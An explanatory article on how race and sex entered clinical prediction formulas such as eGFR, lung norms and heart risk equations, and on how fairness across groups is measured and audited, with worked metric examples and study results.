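# Race and Sex in Clinical Prediction Models: Measuring Fairness and Deciding Which Inputs to Keep

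## How race and sex came into medical formulas

A clinical prediction model is a formula or machine-learning model that turns a patient's data into an estimated risk or measurement. Some estimate how likely it is that a patient already has a disease, and others estimate the chance of a later event, such as a broken hip, a heart attack or death in surgery. The simplest need no computer. The STONE score, for patients who arrive in an emergency department with pain in the side, gives up to 13 points based on sex, race, how suddenly the pain began, nausea and blood in the urine. A higher total means that a kidney stone is more likely. Software fits the most complex models to the records of very large numbers of patients, and these models run inside a hospital's record system, often without the doctor typing anything in. One such tool, in wide use in 2019, estimated patients' medical risk from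 their past health care costs.

Doctors now routinely use formulas that include a patient's race or sex. MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, reports that more than 900,000 American clinicians use its tools every month, and many of those tools ask for race or sex. Since about 2019, doctors have argued openly over whether formulas should include them.

An estimate changes a patient's care when it crosses a threshold, the score at which a tool triggers an action such as treatment, referral or an alert. Kidney function, for example, is usually measured by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), in mL/min per 1.73 square metres of body surface, and a lower value means worse function. Suppose a clinic refers patients for a transplant assessment once their eGFR falls to 20. Two patients, one of them identified as Black, have the same age, sex and blood result, and the formula gives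 both 18 before it accounts for race. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2020) reports that the 2009 version of the formula then multiplied the result by 1.159 for patients identified as Black. The multiplier raises the Black patient's eGFR to 20.9, so that patient has to wait until their kidneys are worse, while the other is referred now. At an eGFR of 90, the multiplier would not affect the referral. A change of formula can alter many patients' numbers, but it usually changes decisions only for those near a threshold.

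### Three ways in

The kidney formula uses race as a multiplier to correct a measurement. Measuring filtration directly is cumbersome, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood that comes largely from muscle. The developers saw higher average creatinine among Black people than among white people, so they added a race coefficient, a number that multiplies the result for patients recorded as belonging to one race. They added a coefficient for sex in the same way. An older version of the formula multiplied the result by 1.210 for Black patients and by 0.742 for women. The race coefficient was based partly on the claim that Black people have more muscle, which later analyses called into question. When the claim is wrong for a given patient, the multiplier makes failing kidneys look healthier than they are. The Markup's investigative article *Is the patient Black?*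 (2025) describes years of delayed access to transplants for Black patients as a result. Defenders of the coefficient warned that without it, doctors might overdiagnose kidney disease in Black patients and overtreat them.

Lung tests have used race to choose the norm for a patient's result. FEV1, the volume of air a person can blow out in one second, is hard to interpret alone because tall people have bigger lungs. Software therefore compares it with the value expected in a healthy person of the same age, sex and height and, if the norm is race-specific, the same racial group. A reading below the fifth percentile of the healthy group conventionally counts as abnormal. With race-specific norms, a Black patient and a white patient of the same age, sex and height can blow out the same volume and only one of them gets an abnormal result. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) explain in *What Medicine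 Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* that a group's lungs may be weaker on average because of pollution, hazardous work or poverty. A norm built from that group then makes the damage look normal, and doctors miss disease. But using one norm for everyone can keep people out of jobs that require a breathing test, and US rules for cotton workers made race adjustment compulsory in 1978 to protect Black applicants.

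Heart disease risk calculators have used race as a predictor in the same way as smoking or blood pressure. Pharmacy Times' *Race-Based Medicine in the Modern Era* (2026) repeats an example from the 2013 American guideline in which two women have otherwise identical risk factors, but the equations give the white woman a ten-year risk of 2.1% and the Black woman 3.0%. The race term reflects whatever made heart disease more common among the Black people the developers studied, such as income, housing, quality of care, and conceivably some biology. The equations apply that average to each new Black patient, including those who never lived under those conditions.

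A race term that raises a patient's estimated risk can help or harm the patient, depending on what the doctor does with the estimate. A higher heart risk makes a doctor more likely to prescribe a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, but a higher surgical risk may make a doctor less likely to operate. Vyas and colleagues found that changing a low-risk bypass patient's race from white to Black in the Society of Thoracic Surgeons' calculator raised the estimated risk of death from 0.492% to 0.586%. They worried that such figures could steer patients away from surgery they need.

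The three uses also differ in how well researchers can check them. They can compare a kidney formula's estimate with directly measured filtration, and they can follow patients for ten years to see who has a heart attack. A lung norm predicts how well a person would breathe in good health, so researchers cannot check it this way in the many patients who are already ill when they take the test.

Developers added most of these terms by running a regression on a data set of patients and outcomes and keeping the characteristics associated with the outcome. Since minority patients in the United States routinely have different outcomes from white patients, race was often one of those characteristics. Vyas and colleagues call this logic defensible as far as it goes, but object that developers moved from a correlation to an adjustment without asking what race stood for. The surgeons' society wrote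 of its own race term that "we do not know the underlying mechanism". The study behind a calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean found that marital status and type of insurance were also associated with success, but the calculator included race and ethnicity and left those two out. The STONE score gave three points to anyone who was not Black, but an outside team later found that race did not predict kidney stones.

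Sex is in more tools than race, and its use has had less scrutiny. Davis, Danielsen and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 602 tools on MDCalc in *The extent of gender/sex variables included in clinical algorithms across medical specialties* and found a gender or sex input in 112 of them (18.6%). Some tools add or subtract points for it, and others use it to interpret another input. Fewer than half of the 112 came with any justification for including it, and developers had since updated only five.

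### What the record holds

Race in a medical record may be the patient's own answer on a form or a registration clerk's guess from a face or surname. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a 2021 brief from an American health policy research organisation, reports substantial misclassification in electronic records compared with what patients say about themselves, with the largest discrepancies among people who identify as Hispanic. Research data have the same weakness. For the 2012 international lung function norms, investigators assigned every participant from certain study sites to the same racial category.

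Racial categories are coarse and change over time. US federal statistics recognised four races in 1977, five from 1997 and six since 2024, when "Middle Eastern or North African" was added. Clinical tools follow no standard list. *Online database of clinical algorithms with race and ethnicity* (Visweswaran, Sadhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 49 distinct labels across the calculators it covers, including an "other" that most online versions do not explain. People of mixed parentage fit the categories worst. A calculator for urinary infections in small children treated a child as Black if the family described the child as fully or partially Black, while the American version of a widely used fracture calculator offered no estimate for multiracial patients. No guideline told doctors whether to apply the kidney formula's race coefficient to someone with a white mother and a Black father. In a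 survey of 994 adults in 43 countries by Adibi, Sadatsafavi and colleagues, between 22% and 43% of respondents, depending on the tool, did not see themselves in the categories offered.

Race is a social classification based on visible traits and history, whereas genetic ancestry refers to the populations from which a person inherited their DNA, which a laboratory can estimate from a sample. The two overlap. Pharmacy Times describes an analysis of two large biobanks in which variants in drug-response genes predicted people's self-identified race fairly accurately, though much less so for people who identified with more than one group. This is limited support for including race in formulas, because a doctor who uses race as a proxy (a variable that carries information about another) has to reason in the opposite direction, from a broad label to one variant in one patient, and there is more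 genetic variation within racial groups than between them. Testing for the variant itself is better, as the history of the epilepsy drug carbamazepine shows. Doctors first associated a dangerous skin reaction to the drug with Asian ancestry in general, but researchers later traced it to a particular gene variant, and the US Food and Drug Administration now recommends a test for the gene.

Sex and gender raise a similar difficulty. Sex refers to biological traits such as chromosomes, hormones and anatomy, and gender to a person's identity and social role. Many records have had a single field, male or female, for both. Tools use this field for different purposes. In the kidney formula, sex is mainly a substitute for muscle mass. In the calculator for infant urinary infections, it concerns anatomy, since girls and uncircumcised boys share one risk category. In a heart calculator, it might reflect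 hormones, or partly how readily doctors investigate chest pain in women. Davis and colleagues found that tools typically come without a statement of which aspect of sex or gender matters, which leaves doctors with no principled way to choose the entry for a patient whose anatomy, hormones and paperwork do not match.

### The reform movement

The dispute began before the campaign. In 2003 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a debate on race in medicine, and the accompanying commentary called it unwise to stop recording race while genome research was at such an early stage. In 2005 American regulators approved BiDil, a heart failure drug, specifically for Black patients.

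From 2019, medical students led a campaign that changed clinical practice, at first targeting the kidney coefficient in particular. The campaign gathered force after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020, and the article by Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones appeared online that June. Its main table listed thirteen tools or groups of tools from eight specialties, with the inputs of each, the effect of race on the result, and how that might harm patients. The table describes what an adjustment could lead a doctor to do, but for most of the tools it gives no measurement of harm that had occurred. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones objected to race in tools that direct care, but wanted to keep it in descriptive statistics so that inequities stay visible.

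Hospitals acted before most professional societies to remove race from clinical formulas. By the end of 2021, according to KFF, Mass General Brigham, the University of Washington, Vanderbilt and New York City's public hospitals had all dropped race from their kidney function estimates. New York's health department set up the Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms (CERCA), which reported after two years that seven health systems had removed race adjustment from one of its three priority algorithms.

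Visweswaran and colleagues counted 42 risk calculators that use race or ethnicity, which is the figure usually cited. Five laboratory tests and one treatment recommendation bring their total to 48, and developers had removed race from seven of those. The 42 is a minimum because the team searched public websites and journal articles and left out medical software that uses artificial intelligence. Almost none of the makers of that software publish enough to show whether race is an input.

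According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, by May 2026 medical societies had removed race from the standard tools for kidney function, lung function, heart disease risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies had refused to remove it from the calculators of surgical risk and fracture risk, arguing that the loss of accuracy would fall unfairly on underserved patients. This is the main argument for keeping race in the models. Developers of cancer models raise the same concern in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, where they warn that a model without race can predict least accurately for the minority when outcomes really differ between groups.

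Old formulas can also remain in use after an official revision. Pharmacy Times noted in June 2026 that the 2013 heart equations were still widely used, although a replacement without race had been available since 2023. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions moving away from tools that use race. In June 2026, seven years into the campaign, the Council of Medical Specialty Societies announced ENGAGE, a $2.6 million project funded by the Doris Duke Foundation to agree on methods for evaluating race in clinical equations (CMSS 2026).

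### Questions for judging a tool

Vyas and colleagues proposed three tests for a race adjustment: whether robust evidence supports it, whether a plausible causal mechanism explains it, and whether it would relieve or worsen inequity. These tests suit formulas that explicitly include race, but they do not cover models that treat groups differently without a race input. The cost-based tool of 2019, for example, gave white patients higher risk scores because the health system had spent more on them. Some image-reading models can infer a patient's race from a chest X-ray. Evaluators therefore need to measure how a tool treats different groups before deleting a race term, because deleting it first can leave the original problem in place or create a new one.

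1. What does the tool estimate, at what threshold does somebody act on the estimate, and does that action help the patient or burden them?
2. At that threshold, does the tool work as well for women as for men, and as well for each racial group as for the others?
3. If there is a subgroup gap, meaning a difference in performance between groups of patients, where does it come from? The candidates include a badly chosen label (the recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict), thin or faulty data for one group, and a real difference in the disease.
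4. If race or sex is an input, what is it standing in for, and could the clinic measure that thing directly?
5. If the input goes, which patients cross the threshold, in which direction, and what happens to them afterwards?
6. Has the old version actually left the software that clinicians use, and what does the law require of the hospital in the meantime?

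## Measuring whether a model works equally well across sex and race

Evaluators audit a clinical prediction model by running it on patients whose outcomes are already known and whose data the developers did not use to build it. They then split the results by recorded sex and race and compare the errors. The calculations are simple, but choosing which ones to do is hard, because a model can meet one reasonable standard of equal performance and fail another on the same patients.

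### Start with the decision

Which errors matter most depends on the decision the score informs. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), which describes auditing software of the same name, works through three hospital decisions. A score that decides who gets extra support after discharge does most harm when it misses someone who needs help, so evaluators should look first at sensitivity, the share of patients with the outcome whom the tool flags. Missed cases are also the main danger with an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but nurses who hear too many false alarms stop responding, so evaluators should compare sensitivity at a fixed alarm rate. For a score that estimates the risk of dying in hospital, calibration matters most. This is the agreement between predicted risk and the share of patients who have the outcome. Doctors use the predicted risk when they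 discuss with a family how far to go with treatment. If it is too high for one group, they may give up on those patients too early, even if the score ranks them perfectly by risk.

Evaluators should choose the groups in advance. They should include combinations such as Black women, because comparing patients only by sex and only by race can hide a gap. Suppose a model catches 80% of heart attacks in white women and Black men but only 60% in white men and Black women, and the four groups have equal numbers of heart attacks. The model then catches 70% of heart attacks in women, in men, in white patients and in Black patients.

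Treatment can distort the comparison. If doctors act on high scores and the treatment works, fewer of the flagged patients have the event, and the model appears to overestimate risk in whichever group doctors treated most. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) addresses this by estimating what would have happened to each patient without treatment. It combines a model of the outcome with a model of who gets treatment, and the estimate is sound if either model is correct.

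### One score, two groups

Suppose a clinic uses a heart attack risk score that takes only two values, 10% and 50%, and offers a preventive drug to anyone above a 20% threshold. Groups A and B have 1,000 patients each, and 100 patients in group A and 300 in group B have the high score. The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, so without the drug, half of the patients with a high score and a tenth of those with a low score would have a heart attack. That makes 50 + 90 = 140 heart attacks in group A and 150 + 70 = 220 in group B.

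| Measure | Formula | Clinical question | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | patients with the outcome ÷ all patients, at each score | Does a score of 50% mean a 50% risk? | 10% and 50%, as predicted | 10% and 50%, as predicted |
| AUROC | share of pairs (one patient with the outcome, one without) that the score ranks correctly, ties counting half | How well does the score tell the two kinds of patient apart? | 0.65 | 0.74 |
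| Sensitivity | flagged patients with the outcome ÷ all patients with the outcome | How many of the patients who need the drug get it? | 50/140 = 36% | 150/220 = 68% |
| False positive rate | flagged patients without the outcome ÷ all patients without it | How many of the others take it for nothing? | 50/860 = 5.8% | 150/780 = 19.2% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | flagged patients with the outcome ÷ all flagged patients | How likely is a flagged patient to need the drug? | 50% | 50% |
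| Net benefit at threshold *t* | (rightly flagged − wrongly flagged × *t*/(1 − *t*)) ÷ all patients | Does acting on the score do more good than harm? | 37.5 per 1,000 | 112.5 per 1,000 |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against false positive rate at every possible threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When a model produces only two score values, AUROC equals (1 + sensitivity − false positive rate) ÷ 2. AUROC does not depend on the clinic's threshold, so it is convenient for comparing models but a poor guide to how a model performs at a threshold of 20%.

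Because real scores take many values, evaluators check calibration by sorting each group's patients into bands of similar predicted risk and plotting predicted against observed risk. They often condense the plot into an expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed risk across the bands, weighted by the number of patients in each. This average can hide a large error in one band. In Roy and colleagues' simulated patients, the worst band was off by 34 percentage points on average, about five times the expected calibration error.

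Net benefit uses the treatment threshold to weigh needless treatments against useful ones. A doctor who treats at a risk of 20% accepts four needless treatments for each useful one, so each needless treatment counts as a quarter of a useful one. In group A, 50 useful and 50 needless treatments give a net benefit of 50 − 0.25 × 50 = 37.5. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains the decision curve, the usual graph of net benefit at every threshold, which includes lines for treating everyone and treating nobody. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero. Treating everyone would give −75 per 1,000 in group A and 25 in group B, so the clinic does better with the score in both groups.

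Each of these figures needs a confidence interval, whose width depends mainly on how many patients had the outcome. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 28% to 44% in group A, which had 140 heart attacks, and from about 62% to 74% in group B, which had 220. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

It is much harder to say which group the score serves worse. Sensitivity is worse in group A, where the clinic misses 90 of 140 heart attacks. The false positive rate is worse in group B, where almost one in five patients who would have stayed well without the drug takes it. Calibration and PPV are the same in both groups.

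### Why the measures conflict

Researchers sort fairness measures by three criteria, which *Towards Fair Predictions* (Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) sets out for risk scores. Independence means that predictions do not depend on group, so the model flags the same share of each group. The example fails this because the model flags 10% of group A and 30% of group B. Separation means that predictions do not depend on group among patients with the same outcome, which requires equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates. The example fails this too. Sufficiency means that patients with the same score have the same risk whatever their group, which is true in the example.

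The best-known clash between these criteria came from criminal justice. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Defenders of COMPAS replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, because four quantities are tied together by arithmetic. If *p* is the share of a group that has the outcome, then

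false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × sensitivity

In the example, PPV is 50% in both groups, so the middle term is 1. The formula gives 0.163 × 36% = 5.8% in group A and 0.282 × 68% = 19.2% in group B. When PPV is equal and *p* differs, sensitivity and the false positive rate cannot both be equal. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so at any cut-off with equal PPV, sensitivity or the false positive rate had to differ between the two groups.

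Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version that needs no threshold. Let *x* be the average score of patients who have the outcome and *y* the average score of those who do not. In a calibrated group the average score equals *p*, the share of patients who have the outcome, so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. If *x* and *y* are the same in two groups with different values of *p*, the equation can hold for both only if *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which is perfect prediction. A calibrated score can therefore give patients with the same outcome the same average score in both groups only if prediction is perfect or the disease is equally common in both. In the example, patients who would have a heart attack have an average score of 24% in group A and 37% in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that meeting the conditions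 approximately requires data close to one of those two cases.

Unequal sensitivity therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is faulty, because some gap has to appear whenever a disease is more common in one group and the score is calibrated. But the theorem doesn't determine the size of the gap, and calibration is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. The clinic could give everyone in group A a score of 14% and remain perfectly calibrated there, yet it would treat none of them and miss all 140 heart attacks. A model with little information about one group can likewise give its members scores that are accurate on average but don't distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients, which shows up as low sensitivity or AUROC.

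Researchers disagree about which criterion should take priority. Wang and colleagues prefer separation when a hospital has to ration a scarce resource, because patients with the same need should have the same chance of getting it. Supporters of calibration argue that doctors apply one threshold to everybody, so if the score underestimates risk in one group, its members have to be sicker to reach the threshold. Independence has fewer supporters in medicine, where risks often differ between groups, but it becomes more attractive when evaluators distrust the label. For example, an audit that checked the cost-based tool of 2019 against spending records would have missed its bias.

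Attempts to correct a model face the same conflict. Roy and colleagues tested two methods in 48 runs on simulated data. Recalibrating the scores separately for each group improved calibration in 33 runs but narrowed the gap in error rates between groups in only 19. Giving each group its own threshold narrowed that gap in all 48 runs, but it requires the hospital to know each patient's group when it uses the score and to treat patients with the same estimated risk differently depending on their group.

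### Ranking patients from different groups

A separate AUROC for each group compares patients only with others in the same group. Suppose a programming error halves every score in group B, so that 50% becomes 25%. The order within group B does not change, so its AUROC stays at 0.74. But patients in group B now rank below patients in group A who had the same score before the error, and a clinic that gives 100 places to the highest scorers could give them all to group A. Checking calibration in each group would reveal the error.

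The cross-group AUROC, or xAUC, closes that gap by comparing patients with the outcome from one group to patients without it from the other. After the halving, in 88% of pairs the score ranks a group A patient who will have a heart attack above a group B patient who will not. This falls to 64% when the patient who will have the heart attack is from group B and the other is from group A.

Wang and colleagues extended the idea to predictions of when an event happens. They started from the concordance index, a relative of AUROC that measures how often the patient who has the event sooner also has the higher score. Their cross-group version, xCI, compares patients from different groups and is calculated separately according to which group's patient has the event first. Among models of ten-year stroke risk built on three American cohort studies, the standard regression model had similar concordance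 within each group, at 0.72 for Black participants and 0.75 for white participants. In pairs of one Black and one white participant, it ranked the two correctly 83% of the time when the Black participant had the earlier stroke, but 62% of the time when the white participant did.

They found a smaller gap in PREVENT, the American Heart Association's heart risk equations, which leave out race and use separate formulas for women and men. In about 20,000 patients from Truveta, a database of American health records, PREVENT correctly ranked the risk of all cardiovascular disease in 82.5% of pairs of women and 74.5% of pairs of men. But in pairs of one man and one woman, it was right 81.5% of the time when the man had the earlier event and 75.5% when the woman did.

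Removing the group variable can shrink the gap in how well a model ranks pairs of people from different groups, without changing how well it ranks people within each group. Wang and colleagues modeled mortality among 7,874 older residents of a Minnesota county. In pairs of one man and one woman, the model ranked the two correctly 80% of the time when the man died first and 43% when the woman did, which is worse than guessing. Without sex as an input, the figures were 64% and 63%. When the researchers then altered two blood measurements in the data to track sex, the gap returned (77% and 46%), although the model still had no sex input.

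Cross-group gaps need the same care as gaps in sensitivity, because even a perfectly calibrated score can produce them. In the worked example before the halving, such a score has a cross-group figure of 0.81 when the heart attack patient is from group B and 0.58 when that patient is from group A. Much of the asymmetry between men and women in heart disease, or between Black and white Americans in stroke, could arise in the same way, from real differences in how often the disease occurs. Cross-group figures are useful when patients have to be queued, because they describe who would come first, but a gap between them doesn't show that the order is wrong.

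The number of cross-group figures also grows quickly, to 16 for four groups. In August 2026, *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, by Wang, Hong and colleagues, proposed using one figure per group, calculated from every pair of patients with at least one member from that group. This figure can be a group-level AUROC (gAUC) or its concordance counterpart (gCI). The paper tested both on PREVENT in 166,088 patients. The ordinary concordance index was almost identical for Black, white and Asian patients, at 0.777, 0.776 and 0.769. By gCI, the model performed best for Asian patients, at 0.840, compared with 0.765 for Black patients and 0.767 for white patients. By gAUC, it performed worst for Asian patients, at 0.710, compared with 0.790 and 0.789. The two measures also gave opposite results for Hispanic patients and for people with public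 insurance.

One possible reason is how the measures handle incomplete follow-up. The concordance index uses only pairs in which one patient had the event before observation of the other ended, whereas the AUROC counts anyone without a recorded event as event-free, including people who left the database early. Whatever the cause, Wang and colleagues had not yet worked out the statistical properties of the new measures and warn against using them alone, so it would be premature for an audit to draw a conclusion about Asian patients from either one.

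### Equal numbers and worse care

Forcing sensitivity to be equal across groups can leave patients worse off, as the worked example shows. The clinic could equalise sensitivity by offering the drug to only 157 of the 300 high scorers in group B, picked at random. Sensitivity in group B would fall to 36%, matching group A, but about 71 more people heading for a heart attack would go without the drug, and nobody in group A would gain. Alternatively, the clinic could raise group A's sensitivity to 68% by also treating 455 of its low scorers. Each of them has a 10% risk, half the level at which the drug is worth taking, so net benefit in group A would drop from 37.5 to about −19 per 1,000, which is worse than treating nobody.

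Philosophers call the first of these moves levelling down. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) objects that methods that enforce strict equality tend to do this in practice, and argues that health care should raise the groups that are worst off. This is a strong objection to forced equality, but it does not excuse leaving a gap alone, because the clinic can look for better predictors for group A without making predictions worse for group B.

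Ordinary net benefit does not compare groups well. A policy of treating nobody scores zero in every group, though it does far more damage where the disease is common. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore put the disease back into the formula:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit

Here π is the share of the group that has the outcome without treatment, and λ is the share of those cases that treatment prevents. A value of 1 means that the group has no burden from the disease, and 0 means that everyone in it has the outcome and nobody gets treatment. Suppose the heart drug halves the risk. Before the clinic adopts the score, the value is 860 per 1,000 for group A and 780 for group B, a gap of 80. With the score, the values rise to 879 and 836, a gap of about 43. The score nearly halves the gap, even though its sensitivity and false positive rates differ between the groups, because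 group B had more disease to prevent.

They tested the measure on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, with a model that refers people to a diabetes prevention programme at a five-year risk of 15%. They set λ to 0.58, based on a trial of such a programme. With nobody referred, the measure was 9,801 per 10,000 for white participants and 9,380 for Asian participants. A model that included ethnicity raised these to 9,808 and 9,435, which narrowed the gap by 48 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). The same model without ethnicity underestimated risk in Asian participants, who gained 32 fewer (16 to 49) than with the model that included it. Referring a random 5% of everyone also narrowed the gap, by 25, but it left both groups worse off, so an evaluator who tracked only the gap would have counted it as progress.

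When there are enough places for everyone, improving care in one group takes nothing from another, so maximising total benefit doesn't conflict with helping the worst-off group. When places are limited, the two goals can conflict. In a second test, on lung cancer screening, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues capped scans at 3% of the population. Choosing thresholds that favoured the most deprived fifth of participants could raise that group's benefit by up to 4.2 per 10,000 while lowering the overall total by at most 0.8. On those figures, giving the worst-off group some priority seems to reduce the total by little compared with what the group gains, although both numbers are tiny.

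Subgroup net benefit depends on the chosen values of λ and the threshold. If a drug works less well in one group, or its members cannot attend the programme, the group will not get the calculated benefit. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) makes a related criticism of the ordinary decision curve for a whole population, which implicitly gives a detected case the same value in every group. It also notes that the subgroup version needs more information about those values. Researchers often lack that information for small groups. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues (2025) nonetheless recommend that developers routinely report subgroup net benefit, and reporting it over a range of λ would be sensible.

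### Sixty-two metrics

In *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) searched five databases for work published between 2014 and October 2024 and extracted 62 fairness metrics from 41 studies. Of the 62, only 18 were proposed for health care, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measured clinical utility. Nearly half of the studies came from AI conferences and journals, and many of the metrics had no clear medical rationale and little testing on clinical data.

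They recommend comparing AUROC between groups, provided that evaluators also compare calibration and show a calibration plot for each group. They accept differences in sensitivity and false positive rate as description if evaluators report both, but caution that the threshold behind them is often arbitrary. They advise against comparing overall accuracy, which counts a missed cancer and a needless scan as equally bad. They also advise against equalised odds, which merges sensitivity and false positive rate into one figure, so a reader can't tell which kind of error differs. The KAISEN software uses such a figure, the larger of the two gaps, as its main test, but it also prints the separate rates, which are more informative.

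Matos and colleagues question whether models should aim for equal performance across groups. A drop in AUROC from 0.90 in one group to 0.80 in another may matter much less than a drop from 0.70 to 0.60, where the model is close to useless for the second group. They suggest setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group, though they note that a group that benefits less at the start may be the first to suffer as the model ages. A minimum is the better rule for deciding whether to use a tool, but differences between groups are still worth examining because they are often the first sign of a problem with the data. The review did not test the metrics against each other, so its ratings are expert judgement.

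### Small groups and missing records

Most metrics in the review had no confidence intervals, and this matters most for the groups that audits are meant to protect. If group A had 100 patients instead of 1,000, it would have 14 heart attacks, of which the score would catch 5. The sensitivity would still be 36%, but its 95% interval would run from about 16% to 61%, and the gap with group B could be large or almost nothing. Even a large database can contain few events in a subgroup. The PREVENT test set of 166,088 patients included 9,175 Black patients, and only 1.8% of all patients had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. At that rate, about 160 Black patients would have had an event, about 90 of them women.

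Roy and colleagues calculated how many patients an audit needs to detect a true gap of five percentage points in error rates. With 500 patients in each group, it would detect the gap 9% of the time, compared with 73% for 8,000 and 88% for 12,000. In their simulated test data, the median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest combination they examined, Black patients without insurance, had 30. They recommend printing the smallest detectable gap beside each result. For age, the software found an average gap of 11 points that was not statistically significant for any of 16 diseases. The smallest gap it could reliably have detected was 33 points, so the result provides almost no information about whether error rates differ by age.

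Other parts of the software can also miss a problem without any warning. One step is meant to distinguish gaps caused by the model from gaps caused by bad labels. When the researchers set it to use the wrong input columns, it reported no material disparity in 36 of 48 runs, though they had planted one in every run. A monitoring step, which checks for gaps that open after a hospital starts using a model, detected 40 of 48 planted changes, after about 3,000 patients on average. It also raised 27 false alarms, all in one of the three simulated populations, so a hospital would have to tune the alarm on its own patients. All of these tests used artificial data in which the researchers knew the right answer, so they show how an audit can fail but are not evidence about gaps in any real hospital.

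Combining characteristics produces many small groups, and an evaluator who tests them all will find some gaps by chance. Neher and Wolfson's "unfairness tree" searches for gaps without requiring the evaluator to name the groups first. It splits patients by whichever characteristic best separates those whose risk the model overestimates from those whose risk it underestimates, then splits each part again until no further split is statistically significant. They tried it on six models of death after a heart attack, using data from the large GUSTO-I trial. The trees repeatedly split on age, sex, blood pressure and a bedside grade of heart failure. Because small branches are unstable, Neher and Wolfson advise checking the gaps in fresh data and repeating the analysis without the smallest branches.

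Missing and vague records also limit these evaluations. In the PREVENT test set, 16% of patients had their race recorded as "other", more than the Black and Asian patients combined, and 10% had no recorded ethnicity. Patients without a recorded race may differ from the rest, for instance because they visited an emergency department once and never returned. Evaluators should report them as a separate group rather than drop them.

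Wrong entries are harder to spot, and they usually make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose clerks had recorded a fifth of each group in the worked example as belonging to the other. The measured sensitivity would be 45% in group A and 64% in group B, a gap of 19 points instead of the true 32. If a hospital asks even a sample of its patients how they identify, evaluators can estimate how much the recording errors distort the comparison and correct for them.

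## What audits of hospital models have found

Researchers have found sex gaps and race gaps in hospital prediction models, but neither consistently disadvantages the same group. Most models rank women about as accurately as men. Race gaps are often larger, but some models do better for white patients and others for Black patients. Many estimates of these race gaps come from a few dozen cases or fewer. Differences between types of illness can be larger than sex or race gaps. *Trustworthiness of a machine learning early warning model* (2025) reports that one model had an AUROC of 0.869 in medical inpatients and 0.677 in surgical inpatients, and few sex or race gaps are nearly that large.

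### Early audits

*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning for Clinical Risk Prediction*, an early study by Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, tested the effects of penalising models during training for treating sex, race or age groups differently. The researchers trained models to predict death in hospital, long stays and readmission within 30 days, using 198,644 hospital admissions at Stanford, about 8.1 million in the Optum insurance database and 26,170 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, a public data set from a Boston hospital. The penalties made the models less accurate and increased the differences in calibration between groups, by amounts that varied with the task and the data. These results measure the effects of the penalties rather than the size of the original gaps, so they don't settle how unequal an ordinary model of length of stay is.

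In 2021 and 2022 a team at Stanford audited two models that estimate a patient's risk of dying within about a year and help doctors decide whom to approach about end-of-life care. The models were Stanford's own and the End-of-Life Index from Epic, a large maker of hospital record systems. Because waiting a year to see who died would have taken too long, the team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within a year (two years in primary care), and used "no" as a stand-in for death. The audit covered 338 patients in primary care, up to 150 on cancer wards and up to 305 on general wards.

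The team found no difference between women and men as a whole, although on general wards the Epic index underestimated risk more for white women than for patients overall. On cancer wards, the index flagged 27% of the patients whose doctors would not have been surprised if they died. It flagged 2 of the 22 such patients who were Hispanic with their race recorded as "Other", and none of the 13 men in that group. With 22 patients, the true sensitivity could be between about 1% and 29%, so the result justified further study but did not prove a gap. The doctors may also have overestimated these patients' risk, although the team thought it more likely that the index had underestimated it.

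The audit work averaged 115 person-hours per setting and took eight to ten months. Preparing and analysing the data took 48 of those hours, and getting responses from busy doctors took about the same. Eight of the ten staff who saw the results named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits.

### Death and deterioration

Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, tested a model that predicts death in hospital from a patient's first 48 hours in the MIMIC-III data. Its AUROC was 0.90 for men and 0.88 for women, and 0.89 for white patients and 0.86 for Black patients. The researchers resampled the test data to check whether chance could explain the differences. Of these two gaps, only the one between white and Black patients was statistically significant.

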